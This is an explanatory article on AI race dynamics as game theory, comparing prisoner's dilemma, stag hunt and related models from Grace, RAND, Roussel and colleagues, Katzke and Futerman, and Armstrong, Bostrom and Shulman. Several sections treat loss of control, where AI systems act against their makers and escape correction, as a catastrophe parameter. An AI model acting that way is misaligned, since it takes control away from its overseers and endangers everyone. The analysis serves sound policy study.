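# AI governance as a game with many players: coordination failure, strategic play and the limits of the game-theoretic view

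## What does it mean to treat AI development as a game?

AI governance is the study and practice of steering AI development through laws, treaties, company policies and informal norms. Much of it concerns the few companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly American and Chinese, and the governments of those two countries. Many people in these organisations say they fear what such systems could do. One fear is a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. The same people often say that they cannot slow down because a rival would not. This is a claim about strategy, so both writers who accept it and writers who reject it have turned to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

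Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the claim an influential form in 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, billions of automated scientists could take a country through decades of military progress in a few years. A lead of a year or two (perhaps only months) might then let that country disarm a rival, nuclear weapons included. He reasons that any government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also understand how much the leader stands to gain. Each side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would fear that the other already had. He therefore thinks a safety treaty "seems fanciful" and arms control around the arrival of superintelligence would be "extremely unstable".

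Aschenbrenner supports this by comparing a halt to AI development with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building more. An agreement to hold no warheads at all would be far more fragile, because the first country to break it would gain a decisive advantage over all the others. He thinks a halt to AI development would be similarly fragile if the race is close and a few months' lead would decide it.

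In September 2026, after the heads of several American laboratories called for slower AI development, a number of commentators described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, described the laboratories as "trapped in a classic prisoners' dilemma" made more dangerous by the rivalry between Beijing and Washington. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and also to China and the United States. An editorial in the Chinese-language *World Journal*, available in English as Watching America's *AI and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), identified another dilemma between AI companies and their suppliers.

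### One table, four payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately, and each must decide whether to betray the other. Other situations can be analysed the same way if they have players, strategies and payoffs. Players are parties whose choices affect one another's results. A company or a whole government counts as one player, as if it had a single mind. Strategies are the options open to each player, and a payoff is how much a player values, by its own standards, the outcome of a given combination of strategies. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that states value mainly survival, prosperity and their position among other states, and that each picks the strategy that serves those preferences best, given what it expects the other to do.

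*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the table below to represent the view it argues against, that great powers should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and restraint means slowing, pausing or limiting development for safety's sake. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

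| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists have a letter for each of the four payoffs. For A, they are:

- T, the temptation (4): A races while B holds back.
- R, the reward (3): both hold back.
- P, the punishment (2): both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff (0): A holds back while B races.

More generally, racing is "defecting" and restraint is "cooperating". Only the order of the payoffs matters, so 40, 3.1, 3 and −500 would make the same game.

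If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 4 by racing, so A should race. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so again A should race. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best whatever the other player does. The table is symmetrical, so racing is B's dominant strategy too. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained.

Joint racing is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If one player alone stopped racing, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing alone. So a stable outcome can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. The *Game Theory* chapter of the AI Safety Book, a textbook, gives this as the reason an AI race might continue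 even if every participant agreed that it risked catastrophe.

Other games have more than one equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues describe two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than apart. Once both are at the same shop, neither has a reason to switch alone, and the payoffs don't determine which shop they end up at.

### Five games

What a player should do depends on two comparisons. If the rival restrains, the player compares R with T. If the rival races, the player compares S with P. The answers, together with whether the players prefer joint restraint to joint racing, separate the five games that come up in writing on AI. (The last column leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.)

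| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T, P > S, R > P | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |
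| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma over AI, two laboratories or states would both prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, yet each is better off racing no matter what the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, illustrates the game with a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. If both countries keep to the limits, they stay at rough military parity. If one accelerates while the other complies, it gains a decisive advantage. If both accelerate, they end up in a dangerous arms race.

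In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. In the AI version, two governments would gladly hold back if each were sure the other would too, and they race only because they lack this assurance. Shlomit Wagman (2026) describes almost the same condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only where each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also describes the American-Chinese contest as a stag hunt, in which the stag is partly the joint prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

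In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Chicken differs from other games because swerving alone is better than crashing (S beats P), so a driver who is certain that the other will not swerve does best to swerve. In AI development, falling behind is bad, but a reckless race by both players is worse, so each tries to convince the other that it will never slow down. In Kluth's view, the equivalent of the crash could be human extinction.

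In harmony, racing is so dangerous to the racer that each side would stop even if the other carried on, so neither needs to trust the other. Roussel and colleagues describe a harmony case in which racing is "a suicide mission" for the weaker state. In deadlock, the opposite case, both players think the technology is valuable and safe enough that they would rather race together than hold back together. The players therefore see no problem to fix, whatever outsiders think of the race.

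Commentators on AI often name one of these games but describe another. Kluth writes that cooperation would be better for both prisoners if they could trust each other, but that since they cannot, betrayal may be the more rational choice. In a single round of the game in the table above, trust would not help, because a player certain that its rival will hold back still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. Playing many rounds complicates this. According to the editorial that Watching America translated, prisoner's dilemmas arise when nobody will slow down without a clear guarantee that the other side won't take advantage. But if that guarantee would be enough to make a player slow down, the player is in a stag hunt.

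Vaguer descriptions fit more than one game. An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Financial Express says that every company may prefer a more cautious industry while none wants to be the only cautious one, and David Kim's headline, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, makes the same point. In the table's notation, this means R > P and P > S, which holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether a company would still race if it were sure that all the others had stopped.

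### What a model can establish

Game theory shows that certain outcomes are stable if the payoffs have a certain order and the players choose as the theory assumes. The payoff table cannot show whether 4, 3, 2 and 0 describe the preferences of the US or Chinese government.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the payoffs in the race argument to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever alone controls it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who controls AGI; and some other actor is already racing or probably will. The assumptions about domination and security make S so low and T so high. If the loser of the race could catch up within a few years, losing would do less harm and winning would bring less benefit, and the order of the payoffs might change.

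Supporters of racing also make an argument about the values of R and P. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, may need powerful systems to study and perhaps to carry out the work. If so, a slowdown delays safety research along with the danger, and joint restraint is worth less than it seems. All of this is open to dispute, but the disagreements are about technology and politics and can't be settled mathematically.

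Whether a game is a dilemma can depend on a single term in its payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game with single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, where unsafe development takes the place of racing. Those payoffs make each round a deadlock, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. But the game also includes a private risk of disaster that builds up over the race. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 each over the whole race, while two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better with safety. The unsafe move still looks better in every round, so an analyst who left the accumulated risk out of the payoffs would see no dilemma.

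So people can apply game theory to the same rivalry and reach opposite answers. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest if that state considers losing control bad enough. The reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma above is valid, and neither conclusion conflicts with it, because anyone who derives restraint from a game between two self-interested states has assumed different payoffs or rules.

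Another limitation, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, is that players act on the downsides they perceive. Leaders who underrate a danger will race where a well-informed analyst would have predicted restraint. A model can therefore be wrong about what a government will do even if it is right about what would serve the country's interests.

### Incentives, predictions and fatalism

When people say that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, they may mean that the incentives favour racing, that rivals will therefore race, or that nothing can change this. People tend to conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

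The claim that the incentives favour racing is about payoffs, so one can reject it without being optimistic about human nature. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject it because, they argue, racing is against the interests of even the likely winner.

Predicting from the payoffs that rivals will race requires assuming that governments and companies see those payoffs as the analyst does, and that each acts on them as a single reasoner would. Even these assumptions may not be enough, because perfectly rational players in a stag hunt might end up at either equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not predict which strategy the other player will choose. People who predict a race usually rely on other evidence. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said that China had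 "already rejected" a slower pace. His statement is evidence about Beijing's declared position, and one could weigh it without any game theory.

A player's prediction of what its opponent will do matters more in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the opponent does, but in a stag hunt, the best choice depends on whether the opponent races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and note that a country's own choices influence what its opponent does.

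The strongest claim is the fatalistic one, that nothing can change the situation. Its truth depends on whether outside arrangements could alter the payoffs or the rules. The table can illustrate such a change if we treat its numbers as amounts rather than rankings. If an authority charges every racer 1.5, racing alone brings 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint, while joint racing brings 0.5, still more than the 0 from showing restraint while the other races. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a charge of 3 would make it a harmony game. Financial Express similarly argues that if the same rules bind every leading developer, safety stops being a competitive disadvantage.

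Whether anyone could impose such a charge on two superpowers is a separate and harder question. Sacks thinks they could not even check each other's promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press. His claim about inspection could be false even if every payoff in the table were correct. Others see the same obstacles but are not fatalistic. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely rather than impossible. The editorial translated by Watching America expects no breakthrough soon but still calls the dilemmas "not, in fact, intractable".

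Aschenbrenner is not a fatalist either. He argues that agreements are unstable while the race is close, so he wants an alliance of democracies to build a lead. With a lead of perhaps two years, the alliance could use some of that time to work on safety. Once its rivals understood that they had lost, it could offer them non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. The plan requires Beijing to accept defeat without a last attempt at sabotage. It also requires a lead that, as he himself warned in 2024, American laboratories were on course to lose through poor security.

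## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end their case against racing by raising the value of joint restraint in the payoff table above from 3 to 5, because they argue that cooperation, together with some deterrence, would reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Racing alone still brings 4, so a player whose rival holds back now does better to hold back too. This change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

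Nobody measured the 3 or the 5, though, so anyone who dislikes the result can change the number back. Other writers have tried to derive the payoffs from factors that people can debate separately, mainly how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, how bad that would be, and how much the winner would gain.

### Grace's three races

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, compares three games that people might have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

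In her arms race, building weapons costs a player 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, worth 10. If only one player builds, that player gains 9 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither takes anything and each loses 1.

In her suicide race, any building at all destroys everything. Everyone loses 10, and anyone who built loses another 1.

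Grace's "safety-or-suicide race" lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed, and if the world survives, the rules of the arms race apply. The last column below extends her rules to any probability of doom, p.

| Payoff to one player | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race, 50% doom | Safety-or-suicide race, any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
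| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds (T) | 9 | −11 | −1 | 9 − 20p |
| Both build (P) | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 − 10p |
| Only the rival builds (S) | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A lone builder loses 1 by building, then loses another 10 with probability p or gains 10 with probability 1 − p, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20p. A lone abstainer loses 10 whether the catastrophe happens or the rival wins.

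Grace says that a low enough chance of doom would turn this game into the arms race and a high enough chance would turn it into the suicide race. The thresholds below are calculated from her table, with p as the chance of doom. If the rival abstains, a player gets 0 by abstaining and 9 − 20p by building, so building is better only if p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, the player gets −10 by abstaining and −1 − 10p by building, so building is better only if p is below 0.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45 per cent, a stag hunt between 45 and 90 per cent, and harmony above 90 per cent.

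The stag hunt covers such a wide range because Grace assumes that a second builder adds no danger. A player who builds alone creates the whole risk of doom. If the rival is building anyway, the risk exists whatever the player does, and building means giving up 1 in payoff to avoid being conquered if the world survives.

Grace warns that she made up all these parameters, so 45 and 90 per cent aren't estimates. For example, the model unrealistically treats human extinction as ten times as bad as the cost of a research programme. She concludes only that, even in simple models, it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

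### How sure does a player have to be?

Talking may not be enough for two players in a stag hunt to cooperate. Neither can be certain what the other will do, and one kind of mistake, whether misplaced trust or misplaced distrust, can be much worse than the other.

In Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of doom, a player's best choice depends on q, the probability that its rival abstains. Abstaining has an expected payoff of −10(1 − q). Building yields −1 if the rival abstains and −6 if the rival builds, so its expected payoff is −q − 6(1 − q). Abstaining is better only if q is above 0.8. A player that is 75 per cent sure that its rival will abstain should therefore still build, even though it believes that building has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

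This happens because a player that abstains loses 4 units if its rival builds (−10 instead of −6), while a player that builds loses only 1 if its rival abstains (−1 instead of 0). The assurance needed falls as the danger rises. From the same table, it is 0.9/p − 1, where p is the chance of doom, which gives about 96 per cent when p is 46 per cent, 50 per cent when p is 60 per cent, and 20 per cent when p is 75 per cent. When p is near the lower end of its range, a stag hunt is hardly easier to escape in practice than a prisoner's dilemma.

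### How large is the prize?

Grace's 45 per cent comes from her assumption that doom is exactly as bad as conquest is good, with a small adjustment for the cost of building. Suppose we ignore that cost and measure payoffs relative to a world in which nobody builds. Let W be the value of winning and D the badness of doom. A lone builder then expects (1 − p)W − pD. When p is greater than W/(W + D), this is worse than abstaining, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

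If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at a 50 per cent chance of doom. If doom is nine times as bad, the crossover falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. A person can therefore think AI will probably go well and still have no reason to race against a rival that has stopped.

The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a player whose rival has stopped isn't about to lose. Many people argue for racing by describing what would happen if China won, but that argument assumes that a player who doesn't race will lose. The worse losing would be, the surer a player needs to be of its rival's restraint before it stops racing itself. Suppose that W is 1, D is 9, the chance of doom is 20 per cent, and two racers are equally likely to win. A player then needs to be about 44 per cent sure of its rival's restraint if the harm from losing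 is 1, and about 71 per cent sure if the harm is 5.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, gives an example in which one side would build superintelligence more safely than the other. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If your competitor builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the competitor shapes the order. If your competitor is rushing, you should rush too, because building first lowers the risk and gives you a better result if humanity survives. But suppose that if both sides went slowly, the risk would fall to 10 per cent and the world order would be somewhere between the two. Rushing while your competitor goes slowly would then add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the chance to shape the world order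 may not be worth that.

Whether restraint is worth it depends on what you think of your competitor. Suppose extinction counts as 0, your own preferred order counts as 1, and the order that follows a joint slowdown is halfway between yours and theirs. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and joint restraint is worth more if you value life under your competitor's order at more than one-ninth of life under yours. Someone who considers the competitor's order no better than extinction would rush even if the competitor had stopped, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Here hostility does affect which game is being played, because Carlsmith's slowdown only delays the contest, and the competitor might still win it later.

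Carlsmith also points out that rushing could be a mistake even against a competitor who rushes, because the two projects might fail for different reasons and the second would then add to the danger. If each builder in Grace's game carried its own independent risk, restraint would become dominant at a risk of about 68 per cent per builder instead of 90. At a 50 per cent risk per builder, the assurance needed would fall from 80 per cent to 60.

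### States that only want to survive

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. For the sake of argument, it accepts the assumptions behind that case: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper then describes three dangers that a racing state would have to survive one after another.

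The first danger is war. A rival that understood what was coming would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. A project of this size would be hard to keep secret. The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its maker's. Katzke and Futerman also think AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities rose extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that, if the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

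Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They say that a "non-negligible" probability of these disasters is enough for both the United States and China to prefer that neither builds. People often accept non-negligible risks for large rewards, so this conclusion depends on the paper's assumption that states care only about security. A state with that aim gains almost nothing by winning a race that nobody else has entered, so W is close to zero, and so is the crossover W/(W + D). The argument doesn't cover states that want supremacy for its own sake or for the wealth it brings.

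Their own example shows how much still depends on trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It would then build, because that is the smaller risk. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same.

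Yet the payoffs Katzke and Futerman choose for their trust dilemma require far less confidence in the rival. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make this a harmony game, but their text requires it to go to the state that races.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 per cent sure its rival will do the same. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, which is also a stag hunt, the threshold is about 67 per cent.

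This matters because Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty could work with little enforcement and far from perfect verification, meaning checks that a rival is keeping its promise. They are right that a stag hunt never requires certainty. But their 11 per cent figure assumes that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as joint restraint. They defend this ranking with their three dangers, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so the size of the gap between the two outcomes is a guess.

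### When would a state choose a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues allow states to want supremacy and ask how bad a loss of control would have to be to outweigh it. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and a state's payoff depends on:

- the capability gap, which is how far one state is ahead of the other;
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
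- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence C, where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty σ, which reduces the effect of a lead or a sprint on who wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, meaning no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, or a 15 per cent risk. If the rival's safety level is s′, a state expects

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

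Only the winner's safety counts. The state that loses still suffers the full cost if the winner's system escapes control.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, and this world includes the prisoner's dilemma. Trust is a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

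Their formulas give exact boundaries. For two equally advanced states in a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other doesn't. If the uncertainty doubles, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing against a pausing rival then raises the chance of winning only to about 68 per cent.

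A large lead produces Subversion. If the leading state would win nine times out of ten when both move at the same speed, then for any C between about 1 and 3.7, it pauses and its rival races. Above 3.7, both pause. The leader's decision to pause no longer depends on whether the rival pauses, so neither state has to rely on trust.

These thresholds are low enough to make a moratorium look achievable, but they depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. The choice of 15 per cent doesn't follow from those figures. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gave the same boost in speed, the Trust world would begin at a C of about 6.8 instead of 1.6.

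They also argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, opinion polls, new government AI safety institutes, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This is good evidence that more people worry about AI, but we can infer little from it about how a government would rank a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, which is what C measures.

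### A prisoner's dilemma, under conditions

The title of a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, appears to give the opposite answer. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. In its model, exactly one country will build AGI, and both know the same facts and agree on the benefits and risks.

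The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, its share of the benefits as the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

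Accelerating against a slower rival thus adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected benefits. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80, or 24. Joint restraint gives a country 60. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone gives it 74, so it accelerates. With a cost of 30, accelerating alone gives it only 54, so it holds back if it expects the other to. The assurance it needs in this model is the gain divided by the cost. Here that is 24/30, or 80 per cent, the same as in Grace's example.

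So the title describes only half of the result. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B or c for the actual United States and China. They say that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks, and that their incentives can favour cooperation if both come to think the risks outweigh the benefits. Roussel and colleagues could accept both claims.

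The two models differ on whether a country should hold back without assurance that its rival will too. In the RAND model, no danger is great enough to make a country hold back while its rival accelerates, because both suffer the full harm c as soon as either accelerates. Roussel and colleagues assume that the cautious state might still win, and that there would be no catastrophe if it did. Holding back alone therefore does some good in their model, and it is the best choice when C is high enough.

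Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns on the AI they already have. In this race, restraint can be stable even if the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. If each country must keep to one pace throughout, restraint is stable only if joint restraint brings better returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. That condition is hard to meet if customers prefer whoever has the most advanced product. If countries can react to each other, they can agree to go slowly on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will do so permanently. This threat works when AGI seems far enough away and joint restraint brings better returns in the meantime than joint acceleration. The closer AGI seems, the less the lost returns matter and the weaker the threat becomes.

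### Where the stag hunt breaks down

All these models can produce a stag hunt, but a player's beliefs may put it in a different game. The simplest example is a player who doubts the danger. In Grace's arms race, building only moves wealth from one side to the other, so two builders are worse off than two abstainers even if AI is safe. Real AI, however, might cure diseases in both countries. Suppose that the winner gains 10, the loser loses only 4, and both lose 10 if doom occurs. Two racers with equal chances of winning then do better than two abstainers if the probability of doom is below about 23 per cent. The game is deadlock below that level, a prisoner's dilemma from 23 to 50 per cent, and a stag hunt above 50 per cent.

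Carlsmith regards such a player as a worse problem than a prisoner's dilemma, since it wouldn't sign an agreement even if everyone else were certain to keep it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, deadlock arises only if the cost of accelerating is negative, which they call implausible. But someone who sees little danger and expects faster AI to save lives sooner would believe the cost is negative.

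Restraint can fail even if only one player doubts the danger. If one player in Grace's game thinks the chance of doom is 10 per cent and the other thinks it is 60, the optimist builds regardless of what the pessimist does. The pessimist would abstain if the optimist did, but it knows that the optimist will build, and it prefers building (−7) to being the only abstainer (−10). Both build, although one of them thinks this will probably kill everyone. Katzke and Futerman, Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues all leave this case out. They assume that states are well informed, share one assessment of the risk, or face the same objective cost, and the last two groups name differing beliefs as a subject for later work. This omission is the most serious gap in the stag-hunt argument, since the people running AI companies and governments plainly disagree about the risk.

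A very large prize also brings back the prisoner's dilemma. If winning is nine times as good as doom is bad, the crossover W/(W + D) rises to 90 per cent. Grace describes friends who argue for racing on these grounds. They say that if there is even a small chance of surviving, "the whole future is on the line", and it matters enormously whose values shape it. But they also assume that the other side will build anyway, and racing is the right response to a racer in a stag hunt too. To show that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, they would need to argue that controlling the future is worth the risk even if nobody else is trying to. Some individuals may believe that. Grace mentions people who hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to give their own generation very long lives, and every year of joint restraint makes that less likely.

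The last difficulty is that a pause might only postpone the danger. One objection Grace has heard is that if AI is slowed down, "you'll probably just die a few years later". Her table gives joint restraint a value of 0, as if the pause removed the danger. If a risk r remains after the pause, joint restraint is worth −10r. Building alone is worth −1 in her 50 per cent example, so a remaining risk of more than 10 per cent turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

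Roussel and colleagues are open to the same objection, because they assume that pausing removes the risk completely. If a state that paused still faced a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it won, and racing gave the same advantage in speed as before, the Trust world would begin at a C of about 6 instead of 1.6. Carlsmith's example also depends on the remaining risk. If that risk were 30 per cent instead of 10, you would have to consider your competitor's world order at least 43 per cent as good as your own before restraint was the better choice. At 50 per cent, no competitor's world order would be good enough.

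How players use the time therefore matters as much as whether they stop. Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety research takes time, so he wants it to continue while other development slows. If he is right that this research can succeed, the remaining risk is much lower than the risk of racing. People who think safety research achieves little until dangerous systems are close will expect much less from an early pause.

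### What the choice of game depends on

Most arguments for racing assume that rivals are still racing, so they can't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would be better off racing even if its rivals stopped. A developer who puts the risk of extinction at 10 or 20 per cent, thinks extinction would be many times worse than victory would be good, and expects extra time to reduce the risk would gain nothing by racing if its rivals stopped, so it can't consistently call the race a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who rejects any of those three beliefs might be able to call it one, and one who sees hardly any risk may be in deadlock.

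Players who do hold those beliefs need assurance that the others will stop too. How much they need depends on how bad it would be to stop alone and on whether a second racer increases the danger. The figures above of 11, 67 and 80 per cent all come from illustrative payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones. Players may also hold different beliefs, so Washington and Beijing, or two companies in the same city, may not be playing the same game.

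## Why would developers cut safety when none of them wants to?

The models above give a developer two options, racing or restraint. But a developer that races must also decide how long to test a system before releasing it, how many researchers to put on safety, and whether to stop when a test gives a worrying result. Precautions like these slow a developer down, which may lose it the race. If a disaster would hit everyone, a careful developer's precautions also do little to protect it from a careless rival that finishes first. A developer that dislikes risk may therefore take far more of it than it would without rivals.

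### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

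A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is a form of the winner's advantage discussed above, and it doesn't require hatred. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would leave the loser very vulnerable.

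Suppose there are two teams, e and µ both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, nobody causes a disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to about 0.82 while the other stays at 1, it wins two-thirds of the time. Its AI has an 18 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, yet its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team's best reply is a safety level of about 0.70. The first team then does best at about 0.62, and the cuts continue, each smaller than the one before, with both safety levels approaching 0.5.

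When both teams' safety is at 0.5, neither gains from another cut. Lowering safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the gain is 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain.

Each team still wins half the time, as it would have with complete safety, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both teams would be better off if they could agree to return to complete safety, but each would then be tempted to make the first cut again.

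### More teams and more enmity

When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. In the example above, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for two teams. Cutting safety hurts a team only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in five with five teams. If enmity were 0.5, two teams would choose complete safety, while five would choose 0.4.

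A high µ also makes the race safer, because capabilities then differ widely and a weak team can't make up much ground by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done to change µ, since it depends largely on the technology, although funders might favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

The rule that more teams mean more danger has one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because weak teams take most of the risks and are less likely to win against many competitors. But at an enmity of 1, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 7.3, and at that level the chance of disaster is under 3 per cent in either case. The exception is therefore a poor argument for encouraging more companies to enter a dangerous race.

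So far only the winner's precautions have counted, but a developer that loses the race may also test or release dangerous systems before it ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied this case too. If both sides' precautions matter equally, the two teams in the example above would choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Each team's precautions still slow it down, but now remove only half of the danger.

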